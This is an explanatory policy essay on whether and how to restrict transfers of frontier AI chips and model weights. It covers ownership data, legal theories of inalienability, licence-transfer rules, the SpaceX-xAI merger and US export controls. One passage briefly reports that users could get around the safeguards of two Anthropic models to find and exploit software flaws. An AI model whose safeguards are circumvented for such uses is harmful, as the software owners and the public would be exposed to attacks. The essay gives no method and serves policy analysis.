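# Restricting the transfer of frontier compute and model weights to limit concentration of power

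## How control of AI chips and model weights changes hands

A transferability restriction forbids some transfers of an asset, or allows them only with approval or to certain recipients. One policy idea in AI governance would apply such a restriction to the largest stocks of AI chips and to the weights of the most capable models, so that whoever controls them could not freely sell, lease, pledge or assign that control. The aim is to limit concentration of power, in which one or a few actors can impose their will on the rest without effective checks. The reasoning is that if nobody can buy control of the chips and models, nobody can build up a commanding share of them with money alone.

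Frontier compute means large clusters of advanced AI chips of the kind developers use to train or run the most capable models. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and suitable chips can run the model. Control is the practical power to decide how the chips or weights are used, regardless of who legally owns them. The holder is the person or body with that power, and a transfer occurs whenever control passes from one holder to another.

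### Why chips and weights behave differently

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives the standard account of why chips are easier to govern than model weights. Large-scale training takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power, so outsiders can detect it. Chips are physical objects, so their owner can keep others from using them. Anyone with access can count them and measure their computing power, and only a few companies can make them. Trained models mostly lack these properties. Sastry and colleagues class them with data and algorithms as goods that are easy to share and "non-rivalrous", meaning that one person's use does not leave less for others.

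*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes Kimi K3 as a model of 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, which scheduled the full weights for public release in July 2026. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes and fit on an ordinary hard drive. Copying them costs next to nothing, but running them at a useful speed takes a rack of expensive chips, and chips in use by one user are unavailable to others.

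The seller of a chip cluster loses the computing power that the buyer gains. The seller of model weights still has them unless it deletes every copy, which the buyer has no sure way to check. Trade in chips therefore redistributes a fixed stock and can concentrate it in one place. Trade in weights usually adds a holder, and it concentrates control only when the deal is exclusive in some way, for instance when the buyer takes over the whole developer.

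### One cluster, several parties

Ownership, possession, control and use are often split among different parties. Suppose a chipmaker sells 100,000 chips to a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that investors set up to own particular assets and borrow against them. The vehicle pays for most of the purchase with a secured loan. The chips are the collateral, which the lender may take and then sell or run if the vehicle does not repay. The vehicle leases the chips to a cloud firm, which puts them in its data centre and rents their capacity to an AI laboratory. The laboratory trains a model on them and then runs the model for paying customers.

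The vehicle owns the chips. The cloud firm possesses them, since its staff have the keys to the building and its engineers manage the network. The laboratory uses them, and its customers use them indirectly through the answers they get. Who controls the chips depends on the decision in question. The laboratory chooses which jobs run this week. The cloud firm can physically cut the laboratory off, and can do so lawfully if the contract allows it. The vehicle decides who gets the cluster when the lease ends. The lender has no say unless the borrower defaults, after which it may control all of these decisions.

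Most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a set of estimates from a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, covers who owns chips and not who uses them. When a laboratory rents from a cloud company, Epoch AI counts the chips as the cloud company's. This count is a simplification, because ownership itself can be divided. Outside investors or data-centre developers co-own some of the data centres of xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, and will co-own Meta's planned Hyperion site. A technology company may also own a cluster that a lender has a claim on as collateral. Some firms both rent chips and rent them out. Microsoft, for example, rents chips from smaller cloud companies and rents them on to its own customers. Lenders' claims may well become more common, since Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle now all spend more on capital investment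 than their operations bring in, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026).

Different parties can also own, possess and control model weights. A developer that serves its model from a rented data centre puts a copy of the weights on machines that someone else possesses. A government can exercise control without owning the weights or having a copy. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

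### The routes by which control passes

Control of AI chips and model weights changes hands mainly through nine routes. Several apply only to chips or only to weights, and the same word can describe quite different events.

| Route | Chips | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| First sale | A chipmaker sells new chips, directly or through a server maker | A developer sells its model outright |
| Resale | The owner sells the cluster on and no longer has it | A buyer sells a copy on and can keep one |
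| Lease | The owner hands the machines over for a term and then takes them back | Rare, since nobody can be sure that a copy came back |
| Licence | Minor: it covers the software around the chips | The developer lets another firm run its own copy, on conditions |
| Hosting | A data-centre firm houses and operates another firm's chips | A cloud firm runs a developer's model and so stores a copy |
| Merger | The buyer of a company gets its clusters | The buyer of a company gets its models |
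| Repossession | A lender takes the chips after a default | A lender takes the weights, though the borrower may still have copies |
| Theft | Thieves or smugglers divert the hardware | An intruder makes a copy, perhaps without the developer noticing |
| Publication | Not possible | The developer posts the weights for anyone to download and cannot recall them |

ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* quotes the Google executive Thomas Kurian on three business models for Google's own AI chip, the TPU: Google rents TPUs out through its cloud, sells them for installation in customers' own data centres, as it does with Anthropic, and sells them through a joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone. Google can therefore keep ownership and possession of a TPU while renting it out, or sell it and have no further role.

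A merger has already transferred control of one of the largest stocks of AI chips. Before SpaceX acquired it, xAI was the only major stand-alone AI developer that owned most of the compute it used. The acquisition gave SpaceX control of xAI's clusters without anyone having to sell or move any chips.

Smuggling is the most poorly documented route. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.) The middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the compute in China. These figures include only hardware that physically entered the country. Chinese customers can also rent chips in data centres abroad, which US export rules generally permit, but whether this counts as a transfer is disputed.

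Publication differs from the other eight routes because it gives weights to everyone at once. A rule against all transfers of weights would also block publication, the route that spreads control most widely.

### Market concentration and concentration of power

Economists measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. The recipe is to take each firm's share in percent, square it, and add up the squares:

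$$\text{HHI} = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_n^2$$

Four firms with 25 percent of the market each give a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) of 2,500. One firm with 70 percent and three with 10 percent each give 5,200, because squaring the shares gives large ones extra weight. A single firm with the whole market gives the maximum, 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same result, so an HHI of 2,500 corresponds to four. The US antitrust agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

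Parts of the chip supply chain are far above that threshold. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the supply chain, puts high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip, at 4,174 points, with three firms in the market. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does roughly 90 percent of advanced packaging, the step that joins logic and memory into a working chip, and that share alone contributes 8,100 points. Cloud computing is less concentrated. Amazon has 26 percent of the market, Microsoft 19 and Google 16, according to ABC Color's *El gasto mundial en servicios en la nube crece un 55 %* (2026). Together they contribute about 1,290 points, excluding smaller firms.

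The index also depends on what one counts. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) applies it to business ties between companies, not to chip ownership, and gets 0.054 for compute and hardware on a scale that runs to 1 (540 on the usual scale, which runs to 10,000). The study concludes that the chain is highly concentrated despite this seemingly low value, and in the same data the best-connected tenth of companies account for about 85 percent of the ties.

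Concentration of power differs from a high HHI, though the two often occur together. TSMC's hold on packaging lets it delay or ration supply, but not decide what a laboratory trains or what a finished model does. Conversely, a company with a modest share of the world's chips could have a great deal of power if it alone had a much better model and nobody could overrule it.

In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) argues that the risk to people's rights is greatest when four conditions coincide: a service matters for taking part in economic or social life, its provider is difficult to replace, its decisions are opaque, and the people it affects have no effective review. He does not treat size as wrong in itself, and only the second condition has much to do with market share. A limit on who may acquire chips would affect that condition but not opacity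 or the lack of review. Marciniak focuses on consumers, workers and public bodies, and his test is less informative about a holder strong enough to defy a government, which the definition of concentration of power also has to cover.

### Who holds the world's AI compute

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google owned the most, with the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, or roughly a quarter of the world total, and its own TPUs accounted for nearly 4 million of those (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026). Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips.

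These figures are estimates. Epoch AI converts each chip to H100 equivalents by its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, so one seventh-generation TPU counts as about 2.3 H100s, but real performance varies with the task. Most of the evidence comes from chipmakers' sales reports. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Nvidia often sells through server manufacturers and distributors, so its reports don't directly show where every chip went.

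The shares put rough bounds on an HHI for ownership. Google's quarter contributes 625 points. The other four hyperscalers together hold about 46 percent, which adds about 530 points if they split it evenly and about 1,070 if they split it as unevenly as possible without any of them exceeding Google's share. The total is between roughly 1,150 and 1,700, plus a little for the remaining 29 percent if many smaller owners share it. By the usual test, ownership of AI compute is near the threshold for high concentration and probably below it. Concentration is much higher when measured by country. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, and those two shares alone give almost 5,300 points. The right measure depends on whether the concern is a company or a state. The country figures also track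 location, which differs somewhat from control because American companies run data centres abroad too.

Use looks different again from ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five leading developers at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main owner of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Cloud firms, mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
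| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Cloud firms, mainly Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Its parent, Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Its parent, SpaceX |

The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that the order of the top two is uncertain. The middle estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then, and Epoch AI's best guess is that roughly 16 million of those were running, so the five developers used a little over a third of the compute in operation. Much of the rest ranks posts and advertisements at companies like Meta and Google, or serves other cloud customers. A cap on what one laboratory may own would therefore barely affect OpenAI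 or Anthropic, which owned very little of the compute they used at the end of 2025, while a rule on cloud firms would affect both.

Epoch AI's ownership split stops at the end of 2025, and the stock of chips has grown a lot since. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone, a tenth of what all chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. Google will not keep all of them. Parekh (2026) recounts in the newsletter post *AI* that, within two days in October 2026, OpenAI said it plans to buy TPUs, Oracle became the first major cloud company outside Google to offer them, and Anthropic's share prospectus showed roughly $400 billion of compute commitments tied to them. The laboratories may own more of their compute in future, though a commitment to pay for TPUs can be a contract to rent them rather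 than buy them.

### Who has proposed any part of the idea

Nobody appears to have published a complete proposal that defines the restricted assets, bans their free transfer and aims to limit concentration of power, but parts of one exist. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry of AI chips, which any rule on transfers would probably need, and the redistribution of AI development within and between countries. They also discuss multiparty control, under which no single party could decide to go ahead with a risky training run. They offer these as illustrations, and the nineteen authors differ widely over which, if any, would be desirable. They also list concentration of power among the dangers of governing compute, since whoever decides where chips may go gains some of the power the rule was meant to disperse. One of their safeguards is to exclude small-scale computing. Marciniak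 shares the worry about concentration but calls for other remedies, including interoperability between providers, public research capacity and enforceable rights of review.

The transfer restrictions that governments enforce are export controls, which are not designed to limit concentration of power. For national security reasons, the United States limits sales of advanced chips to China and, in June 2026, limited foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. These controls keep chips and models from particular recipients but do not limit how much a permitted holder may accumulate, so they would not stop one American company from buying every AI chip in the United States.

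## Kinds of transfer restriction, and the sale of the company that holds the asset

Export controls name recipients who may not have an asset, which is only one way to restrict a transfer. Legal scholars have studied the alternatives as forms of inalienability, their term for rules that stop an owner from transferring something. Their examples are mostly land, kidneys and concert tickets, but the distinctions they draw apply fairly well to chips and model weights.

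### Why the law sometimes forbids a sale that both sides want

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) distinguishes three ways of protecting an entitlement, a right that the law awards to one party over another. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement has to buy it at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, someone can take or destroy it by paying a value that a public body sets, as when a government takes land for a road. An entitlement is inalienable to the extent that the law forbids its transfer even between a willing seller and buyer.

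One asset can be subject to all three. In their example, a neighbour who wants a man's house has to pay the price he asks, the government can take it for compensation, and nobody can buy it from him while he is drunk. American chip clusters are already in a similar position. The owner can sell to another American company at an agreed price, the government could take the cluster and pay for it, and export controls forbid sales to certain buyers abroad.

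The main reason Calabresi and Melamed give for forbidding a sale is harm to third parties. Suppose a landowner wants to sell to a polluter. The neighbours could in theory pay him not to, but there are many of them and each would rather let the others pay. The state could instead tax the sale by the amount of the harm. If no polluter would ever pay that tax, a ban gives the same result without anyone having to calculate it. Calabresi and Melamed also see a case for a ban when nobody can value the harm in money in an acceptable way.

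A sale of frontier compute to a company close to dominance looks most like this last case, since there is no accepted price for the public's loss of checks on a company. The comparison with pollution is weaker in another respect, because the argument for a ban over a tax depends on certainty that the polluter will pollute, whereas a company that buys many chips may never use them against anyone. Calabresi and Melamed also warn that a ban on sales makes some group richer whatever the ban's stated purpose, and that this may be the real motive. Companies that already have very large clusters might welcome a rule that stops smaller competitors from pooling theirs.

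Susan Rose-Ackerman's 1985 article *Inalienability and the Theory of Property Rights* distinguishes several kinds of restriction that the word "inalienable" can cover. A legislature can limit who may hold a thing, what the holder must or must not do with it, and whether the holder may sell it, give it away, both or neither. In many countries a person can give away a kidney but not sell it, and can do neither with a vote. Rose-Ackerman later described inalienability as "a second-best response to the messiness and complexity of the world" (quoted in Fennell 2009, *Adjusting Alienability*).

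*Market-Inalienability* (Radin, 1987) calls something market-inalienable if it may be given away but not sold. Radin distinguishes personal property, which is so bound up with its owner that money can't replace it, from fungible property, which is worth its market price to its owner. AI chips are fungible, so Radin's concern for personal property gives no reason to keep them off the market. A rule that allowed gifts but not sales is still interesting for model weights, because developers could publish a model for everyone but could not make an exclusive deal with the highest bidder. Regulators would have to watch for disguised sales, such as a "gift" of weights to a cloud company that signs a generous hosting contract with the developer the same week.

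Fennell is more interested in how a restriction affects people's decisions to acquire a thing in the first place. People who know they can't resell it will acquire it only if they expect to get enough out of using it themselves. This discourages people from buying up tickets or internet domain names just to sell them to someone who needs them more. A ban on reselling chips would likewise discourage investors from stockpiling them in the hope of a shortage.

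A transfer restriction would do much less to discourage a laboratory that wants the chips for itself than a speculator who plans to resell them. Fennell counts it as an advantage that restricted goods tend to go to buyers who value them highly over the long run. With frontier compute, those buyers may well be the companies whose power the restriction is meant to limit. Her argument therefore supports a rule against speculation in chips better than a rule against accumulation.

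### Six designs and one sale

Fennell treats alienability as something lawmakers can adjust by degrees, through measures such as taxes, procedures, holding periods and outright bans. For chips and weights, six designs cover most of the possible restrictions. Suppose a laboratory owns 100,000 chips and the weights of one frontier model, and wants to sell both. Its largest rival makes an offer, and later so does a well-funded newcomer that has no large cluster or frontier model.

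| Design | Rule | Sale to the largest rival | Sale to the newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outright ban | No holder may pass control to anyone | Blocked | Blocked |
| Case-by-case approval | No transfer takes effect until a regulator consents, under a test fixed by law | Depends on the test | Depends on the test |
| Eligible holders only | A holder may transfer only to a body that meets criteria fixed in advance | Allowed if the rival qualifies | Allowed if the newcomer qualifies |
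| Cap | Nobody may receive an asset that would take their total holding above a fixed limit | Blocked if it would break the cap | Allowed |
| Minimum holding period | No holder may transfer an asset until a fixed time after acquiring it | Blocked at first, then allowed | Blocked at first, then allowed |
| Surrender to a public body only | A holder may pass control only to a public body that the law names | Blocked | Blocked |

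Three of the designs (the ban, the holding period and surrender) treat the rival and the newcomer alike. An eligibility rule can even favour the rival. If the criteria are about security, for instance, a large laboratory with guarded data centres and a security department will probably meet them, while a new company may not. Only the cap inherently favours the newcomer. Approval can too, but only if the law requires the regulator to consider how much each buyer already has.

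Even then, judging each deal separately has a weakness. Suppose the seller has 3 percent of the world's AI compute, the rival 9 percent and the newcomer none. The 100,000 chips make up 0.5 points of the seller's 3 percent if they are H100s, since chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If a seller with share *a* transfers *q* percentage points to a buyer with share *b*, the HHI changes by

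$$\Delta\text{HHI} = 2q\,(b - a + q)$$

The sale to the rival raises the index by 6.5 points, and the sale to the newcomer lowers it by 2.5. Both changes are tiny, and a regulator could reasonably approve either sale. But ten purchases of this size from ten such sellers would raise the rival's share from 9 to 14 percent, even though none would add more than 11 points to the index.

A cap deals with this because it applies to the total. If the cap were 10 percent of a world stock of 20 million, the rival could buy two lots of 100,000 chips and no more. But the limit rises as the stock grows. If the world had 40 million H100-equivalents and the rival still had 1.8 million, it could buy another 2.2 million. A cap in absolute numbers would avoid this, but legislators would have to keep revising it as chips improved.

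A cap can also be based on location instead of market share. PolicyRisk's *Title 47, Telegraphs, Telephones, and Radiotelegraphs* summarises an American broadcasting rule, in effect in 1983, that stopped anyone from owning three stations if two of them were within 100 miles of the third and their main service areas overlapped. The regulator could check this with a map, without estimating the number of stations in the country or the size of each one's audience.

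These designs suit chips better than weights. A cap on weights would have to count different models above some level of capability rather than copies, because a second copy of the same model gives its holder almost nothing new. A limit of one such model per holder would stop the rival from buying the laboratory's model, but it would also stop any developer from acquiring a specialised model alongside its general one. With a holding period of two or three years, developers could in practice sell a model only after newer ones had overtaken it. The laboratory could surrender its weights to a public body and still keep a copy, so the public body would gain control without the laboratory losing any.

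All of the stricter designs can leave an asset with someone who no longer has a use for it. Fennell's remedy is a put option, a right to make someone else buy the asset at a price fixed in advance. If this were added to the surrender rule, the laboratory could hand over the 100,000 chips and be sure of payment. Under the surrender rule alone, the public body could refuse the chips or offer nothing. Fennell also considers rules under which an attempted sale changes the owner's rights. For example, a laboratory that offered its cluster to an ineligible buyer might lose the right to refuse a public body's offer. She notes that examining the circumstances of each sale avoids a blanket ban but leaves owners unsure of their rights.

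Porat and Sugarman (2019), in *Limited Inalienability Rules*, examine an intermediate rule that lets an owner transfer something but later take it back. This is at least feasible for chips, which the buyer can return, although a buyer would hesitate to build a business on a cluster it might lose. It wouldn't work for weights, because nobody could confirm that the buyer had kept no copy.

American nuclear law once went further than any of the six kinds of restriction. Until 1964, the United States owned all the special nuclear material (plutonium and certain kinds of uranium) that licensed facilities used or produced, according to a note to the official text on GovInfo. The operators therefore had no fuel of their own to sell. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a government that owned every frontier chip and let laboratories use them. This would prevent private accumulation by concentrating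 ownership in the government.

### Selling the company instead

Everything so far assumes that the laboratory sells its chips and weights. The rival could instead buy the laboratory's shares. The laboratory would still own the same chips, but the rival would now choose the directors, who choose the managers, who decide how the chips are used. This is called a change of control, and a rule that covers only the sale, lease, pledge or assignment of chips wouldn't apply to it.

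American broadcasting law has long had a rule for the sale of a company that holds a regulated asset. Section 310(d) of the Communications Act, whose official text is on GovInfo, covers the licences that stations need to transmit, and it applies when a company wants to buy a broadcaster. The regulator is the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

1. The restriction attaches to the licence. Anyone can buy a transmitter, but it is of little use without permission to broadcast, so the law can control who runs the station without controlling who owns the equipment.
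2. Nobody may transfer a licence without the FCC's consent, whether "voluntarily or involuntarily, directly or indirectly, or by transfer of control of any corporation" that holds it. Buying the broadcaster's shares therefore needs consent just as buying its licence would. The FCC tells licensees that are considering a merger or reorganisation to make sure they comply.
3. The FCC treats the buyer as if it were applying for the licence itself, according to the text in LegalFix's *License ownership restrictions*. A buyer that could not have obtained the licence directly can't get round this by buying the company that has it.
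4. The FCC normally has to wait at least 30 days after giving public notice of the application. The text of section 309 on GovInfo makes an exception for transfers without "a substantial change in ownership or control", which lets a company reorganise itself without the delay.
5. The FCC consents only if it finds that the transfer serves "the public interest, convenience, and necessity".

In the third step, the FCC may not consider whether the public would be better off if the licence went to someone other than the proposed buyer. If Congress copied section 310(d) for AI, the regulator could reject the laboratory's sale to its largest rival because the sale would be bad for the public, but not because a newcomer would make a better owner, even if the newcomer had offered the same price.

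Satellite operators face a similar rule. The FCC's *Assignment or transfer of control of station authorization* (2018) requires approval before control passes in "any corporation or any other entity" that has a station licence. The phrase "any other entity" is useful because many large businesses are partnerships or limited-liability companies, and a rule that named only corporations would invite argument about whether it covered them.

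Nuclear law is similar but applies a different test. Section 184 of the Atomic Energy Act is headed "Inalienability of licenses", but in the terms used here it is an approval rule. It covers licences to run nuclear facilities and rights to use or produce special nuclear material, including indirect transfers through a change in who controls the licence. If one utility buys the parent company of another that runs a reactor, the buyer needs consent even if the reactor and its operator stay the same.

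According to a summary in PolicyRisk's *Inalienability of licenses*, the regulator, now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, has to obtain full information about the transfer, find that it complies with the law, and give written permission. The regulator may also allow mortgages and other liens on a plant.

The nuclear test is narrower than the broadcasting one. It requires the transfer to comply with the Atomic Energy Act, which is mainly about safety and security, so a competent and trustworthy operator could pass even if it already ran many reactors. The broadcasting test is based on the public interest, which gives the FCC more room to consider how many stations the buyer already has. A law meant to limit concentration of power would need the broader test, or the narrower one with a limit on holdings added.

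Both laws also depend on an existing licence. The United States requires no general licence to own a large AI cluster or to hold the weights of a frontier model. Congress would have to create one, or at least a register of holders, before it could require consent to the transfer of a holder's shares. It would also have to decide who needs the licence when one company owns a cluster, a second houses it and a third trains models on it. This is simpler in broadcasting law because each station has one licensee.

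### SpaceX and xAI

SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February 2026 shows why the wording of a transfer restriction matters. Sacra's *Why SpaceX acquired xAI* ranks xAI second to Google among AI laboratories in compute owned, and reports that xAI's first Memphis cluster, Colossus, had 100,000 chips, as in the example above. According to Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026), the deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, and xAI's investors received 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share. At those values, they got about a fifth of the combined company.

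SpaceX acquired xAI through a triangular merger, in which the buyer uses an intermediary company to carry out the merger instead of absorbing the target directly, and the target becomes a subsidiary. NDTV's *The Sale Of xAI Comes With Tax, Financial And Legal Benefits*, which carries reporting by Reuters, describes two intermediaries in Nevada and a surviving xAI that SpaceX wholly owns. xAI kept its own debts, liabilities and contracts. BetaNews' *SpaceX absorbs xAI in $1.25T merger ahead of record IPO* (2026) reports that a Nevada filing lists SpaceX as the "managing member" of X.AI Holdings, which means the owner that runs the limited-liability company. SpaceX thus gained the power to direct xAI, which kept its chips and models.

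A rule against transferring the chips themselves would therefore not have covered the merger, whichever of the six designs it used, but a rule with a clause like section 310(d) would have, at least formally, because a different company now controlled the holder. The merger may not have changed who was really in charge, since Elon Musk led both companies beforehand. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in May before the company sold shares to the public, lists him as chief executive.

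xAI's lenders had faced the same question. Loan contracts often let lenders demand their money back if the borrower comes under new control, and xAI had at least $17 billion of debt by NDTV's account: $12 billion inherited from the social network X, and $5 billion or more on top. People familiar with the merger told Reuters that its structure avoided any duty to repay at the time. Matt Woodruff, an analyst at the credit research firm CreditSights, thought that an ordinary merger might have avoided it too. The contracts made an exception for "permitted holders", a category that included Musk and his affiliates, and SpaceX would presumably count as an affiliate. So the lenders' contracts probably traced control to Musk personally, and on that definition nothing had changed.

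If legislators copied that exception, the merger would fall outside the rule. The exception in section 309 is narrower, applying only if neither ownership nor control changes substantially. Musk was in charge before and after the merger, which suggests that control did not change. The change in ownership is harder to dismiss, because xAI's investors, leaving aside those who had shares in both companies, went from owning all of xAI to owning about a fifth of the company that owns it. Even if the FCC's shorter procedure applied, it would remove only the 30-day wait, and xAI would still need consent.

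The two approaches also give different answers under a cap. If the regulator counts each company separately, the merger makes SpaceX's holding jump, even though the total that Musk controls stays the same. Adding up everything one person controls is closer to what matters for concentration of power, and it would stop someone from staying under the cap by spreading chips among several companies. But it would have given the regulator no reason to look at this merger, even though the deal put rockets, a satellite network, a social network and a leading AI developer inside one company. X had joined the group in much the same way in March 2025, when xAI bought it in an all-share deal that Fortune (2026) puts at $33 billion.

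Other laws can apply to such mergers, but they serve different purposes. Antitrust authorities look mainly at competition, and SpaceX and xAI were not obvious competitors. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews deals for national security risks from foreign investors, and BetaNews got no reply when it asked the two companies about a possible review. Anyone taking over SpaceX would have to ask the FCC first, because SpaceX's satellites need FCC licences, but xAI's chips had no equivalent protection when SpaceX took over xAI.

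A merger with Tesla, Musk's car company, would be a harder case. In November 2026 Parekh, drawing on the Financial Times, described talks between SpaceX and Tesla that were meant to produce a deal by the end of the year. Musk had 84 percent of the votes at SpaceX and 20 percent at Tesla, and could have about 74 percent in a combined company if his special voting shares carried over. xAI's chips would have another new parent company but the same controlling shareholder. Whether control of any chips that Tesla holds would change depends on what control means. If it means a majority of votes, Musk would gain it in the merger. If it means practical power over what the chips do, a regulator would first have to decide whether he already had it as Tesla's chief executive with a fifth of the votes.

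## Whether giving access counts as a transfer

A company can rent another company's chips, or pay a developer to answer its questions with a model, without buying the chips, the model or the company that owns them. The chips and model weights stay in the other company's possession, so a transfer restriction has to specify whether giving this access counts as a transfer.

The US government faced the question of whether access counts as a transfer twice in 2026, first over access to two of Anthropic's models and then over rented chips in foreign data centres. Its aim was national security, as with other export controls, but the cases are still useful because in each one officials applied transfer rules even though the customers received no chips or weights.

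### What export law counts as a transfer

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover four kinds of event.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Sending or taking an item out of the United States | A chipmaker ships chips to Norway |
| Re-export | Sending the item from one foreign country to another | The Norwegian buyer ships them on to Brazil |
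| Transfer (in-country) | A change of end user or end use within one foreign country | The Norwegian buyer sells them to a neighbour |
| Deemed export | Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States | A laboratory in California shows a controlled chip design to an engineer from India |

A "foreign person" is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, or a company incorporated elsewhere. A "release" happens when someone actually reveals technology or source code to a foreign person. "Transfer (in-country)" is narrower than "transfer" as used so far, because it applies only abroad. It is also broader in that a company can make an in-country transfer of chips it keeps, by changing what it uses them for.

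For years BIS held that cloud computing was none of these things, because a company that rents out computing power ships no hardware to the customer and hands over no software or technology. BIS said so in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and the industry has relied on them since, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

### The control on model weights

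The United States once had a rule specifically for model weights. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, added the weights of certain closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) to the list of items that need an export licence. The new entry, 4E091, applied to models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100s could do that many operations in about a month if it used 16-bit numbers and ran at 40 percent of its peak speed.

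The entry covered copies of the weights, not use of the model. Anthropic would have needed a licence to send Claude's weights to a data centre in a country without an exemption, but not to let people in that country send Claude questions. The entry also excluded published weights, so it did not stop developers from releasing a model's weights to everyone.

Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains that companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Shortly before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026), the official notice states that the government never enforced it. So nobody knows from experience whether a licence requirement for weights would have kept them from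 spreading.

### The directive to Anthropic

The Commerce Department treated Anthropic differently in June 2026. According to press reports summarised by Mayer Brown, an American company had warned senior officials that researchers could get around the safeguards on Anthropic's models. Users could then have the models find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is informed" letter to Anthropic. BIS uses such letters to tell a single company, in confidence, that it needs a licence for something the general rules allow. Lutnick's letter required a licence for any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It applied to every foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

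Anthropic could not single out foreign users in time, so it switched both models off worldwide. The letter became public only on 16 June, when Bloomberg published it, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* recounts.

Lutnick's second letter, sent on 26 June, exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It did not exempt Fable 5. Anthropic said the government had approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. On the same day, another developer released its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who they were.

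Commerce withdrew the directive on 30 June, eighteen days after issuing it. Commerce had aimed this restriction on access only at foreigners, but it cut off everyone who used either model, including Americans. A ban on selling the weights would have affected the few companies that might have bought a copy.

### Whether an answer releases a model

The dispute over the directive's legality is mainly about the word "release". Fable 5 users send a prompt over the internet and get an answer back, but they never see the model's weights, source code or design. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing about how the technology works. Harvard Law Review concludes that treating a prompt and its answer as a release of the model would be a considerable stretch.

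Commerce's best reply may be that access amounts to a slow release, because it allows distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. A patient foreign customer could obtain much of a model's capability this way without receiving the weights, and Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing so.

Harvard Law Review compares a chatbot's answers to object code. Programmers write source code, and a computer turns it into object code, which people mostly can't read. With a lot of effort, an engineer can work backwards from object code to something like the source, yet the definition of a deemed export leaves out object code. If the possibility of laborious reconstruction doesn't make object code a release, it is hard to see why it should make a chatbot's answers a release.

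The comparison is good but imperfect, because a company distilling a model only needs to produce one that does similar things, not reconstruct the original weights. Even so, under the distillation argument, almost any paying customer would be receiving an export, including a novelist who asks for help with a plot. Commerce would need a way to identify the customers who ask enough of the right kind of questions to copy the model.

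The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, which Harvard Law Review also discusses. Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. An answer with detailed instructions for making a controlled item might itself fit that definition, and the developer clearly releases the model's answers to users. This theory would justify a rule against certain answers better than a rule against all access. But the June letter named whole models and did not specify any controlled item that their answers would help someone make.

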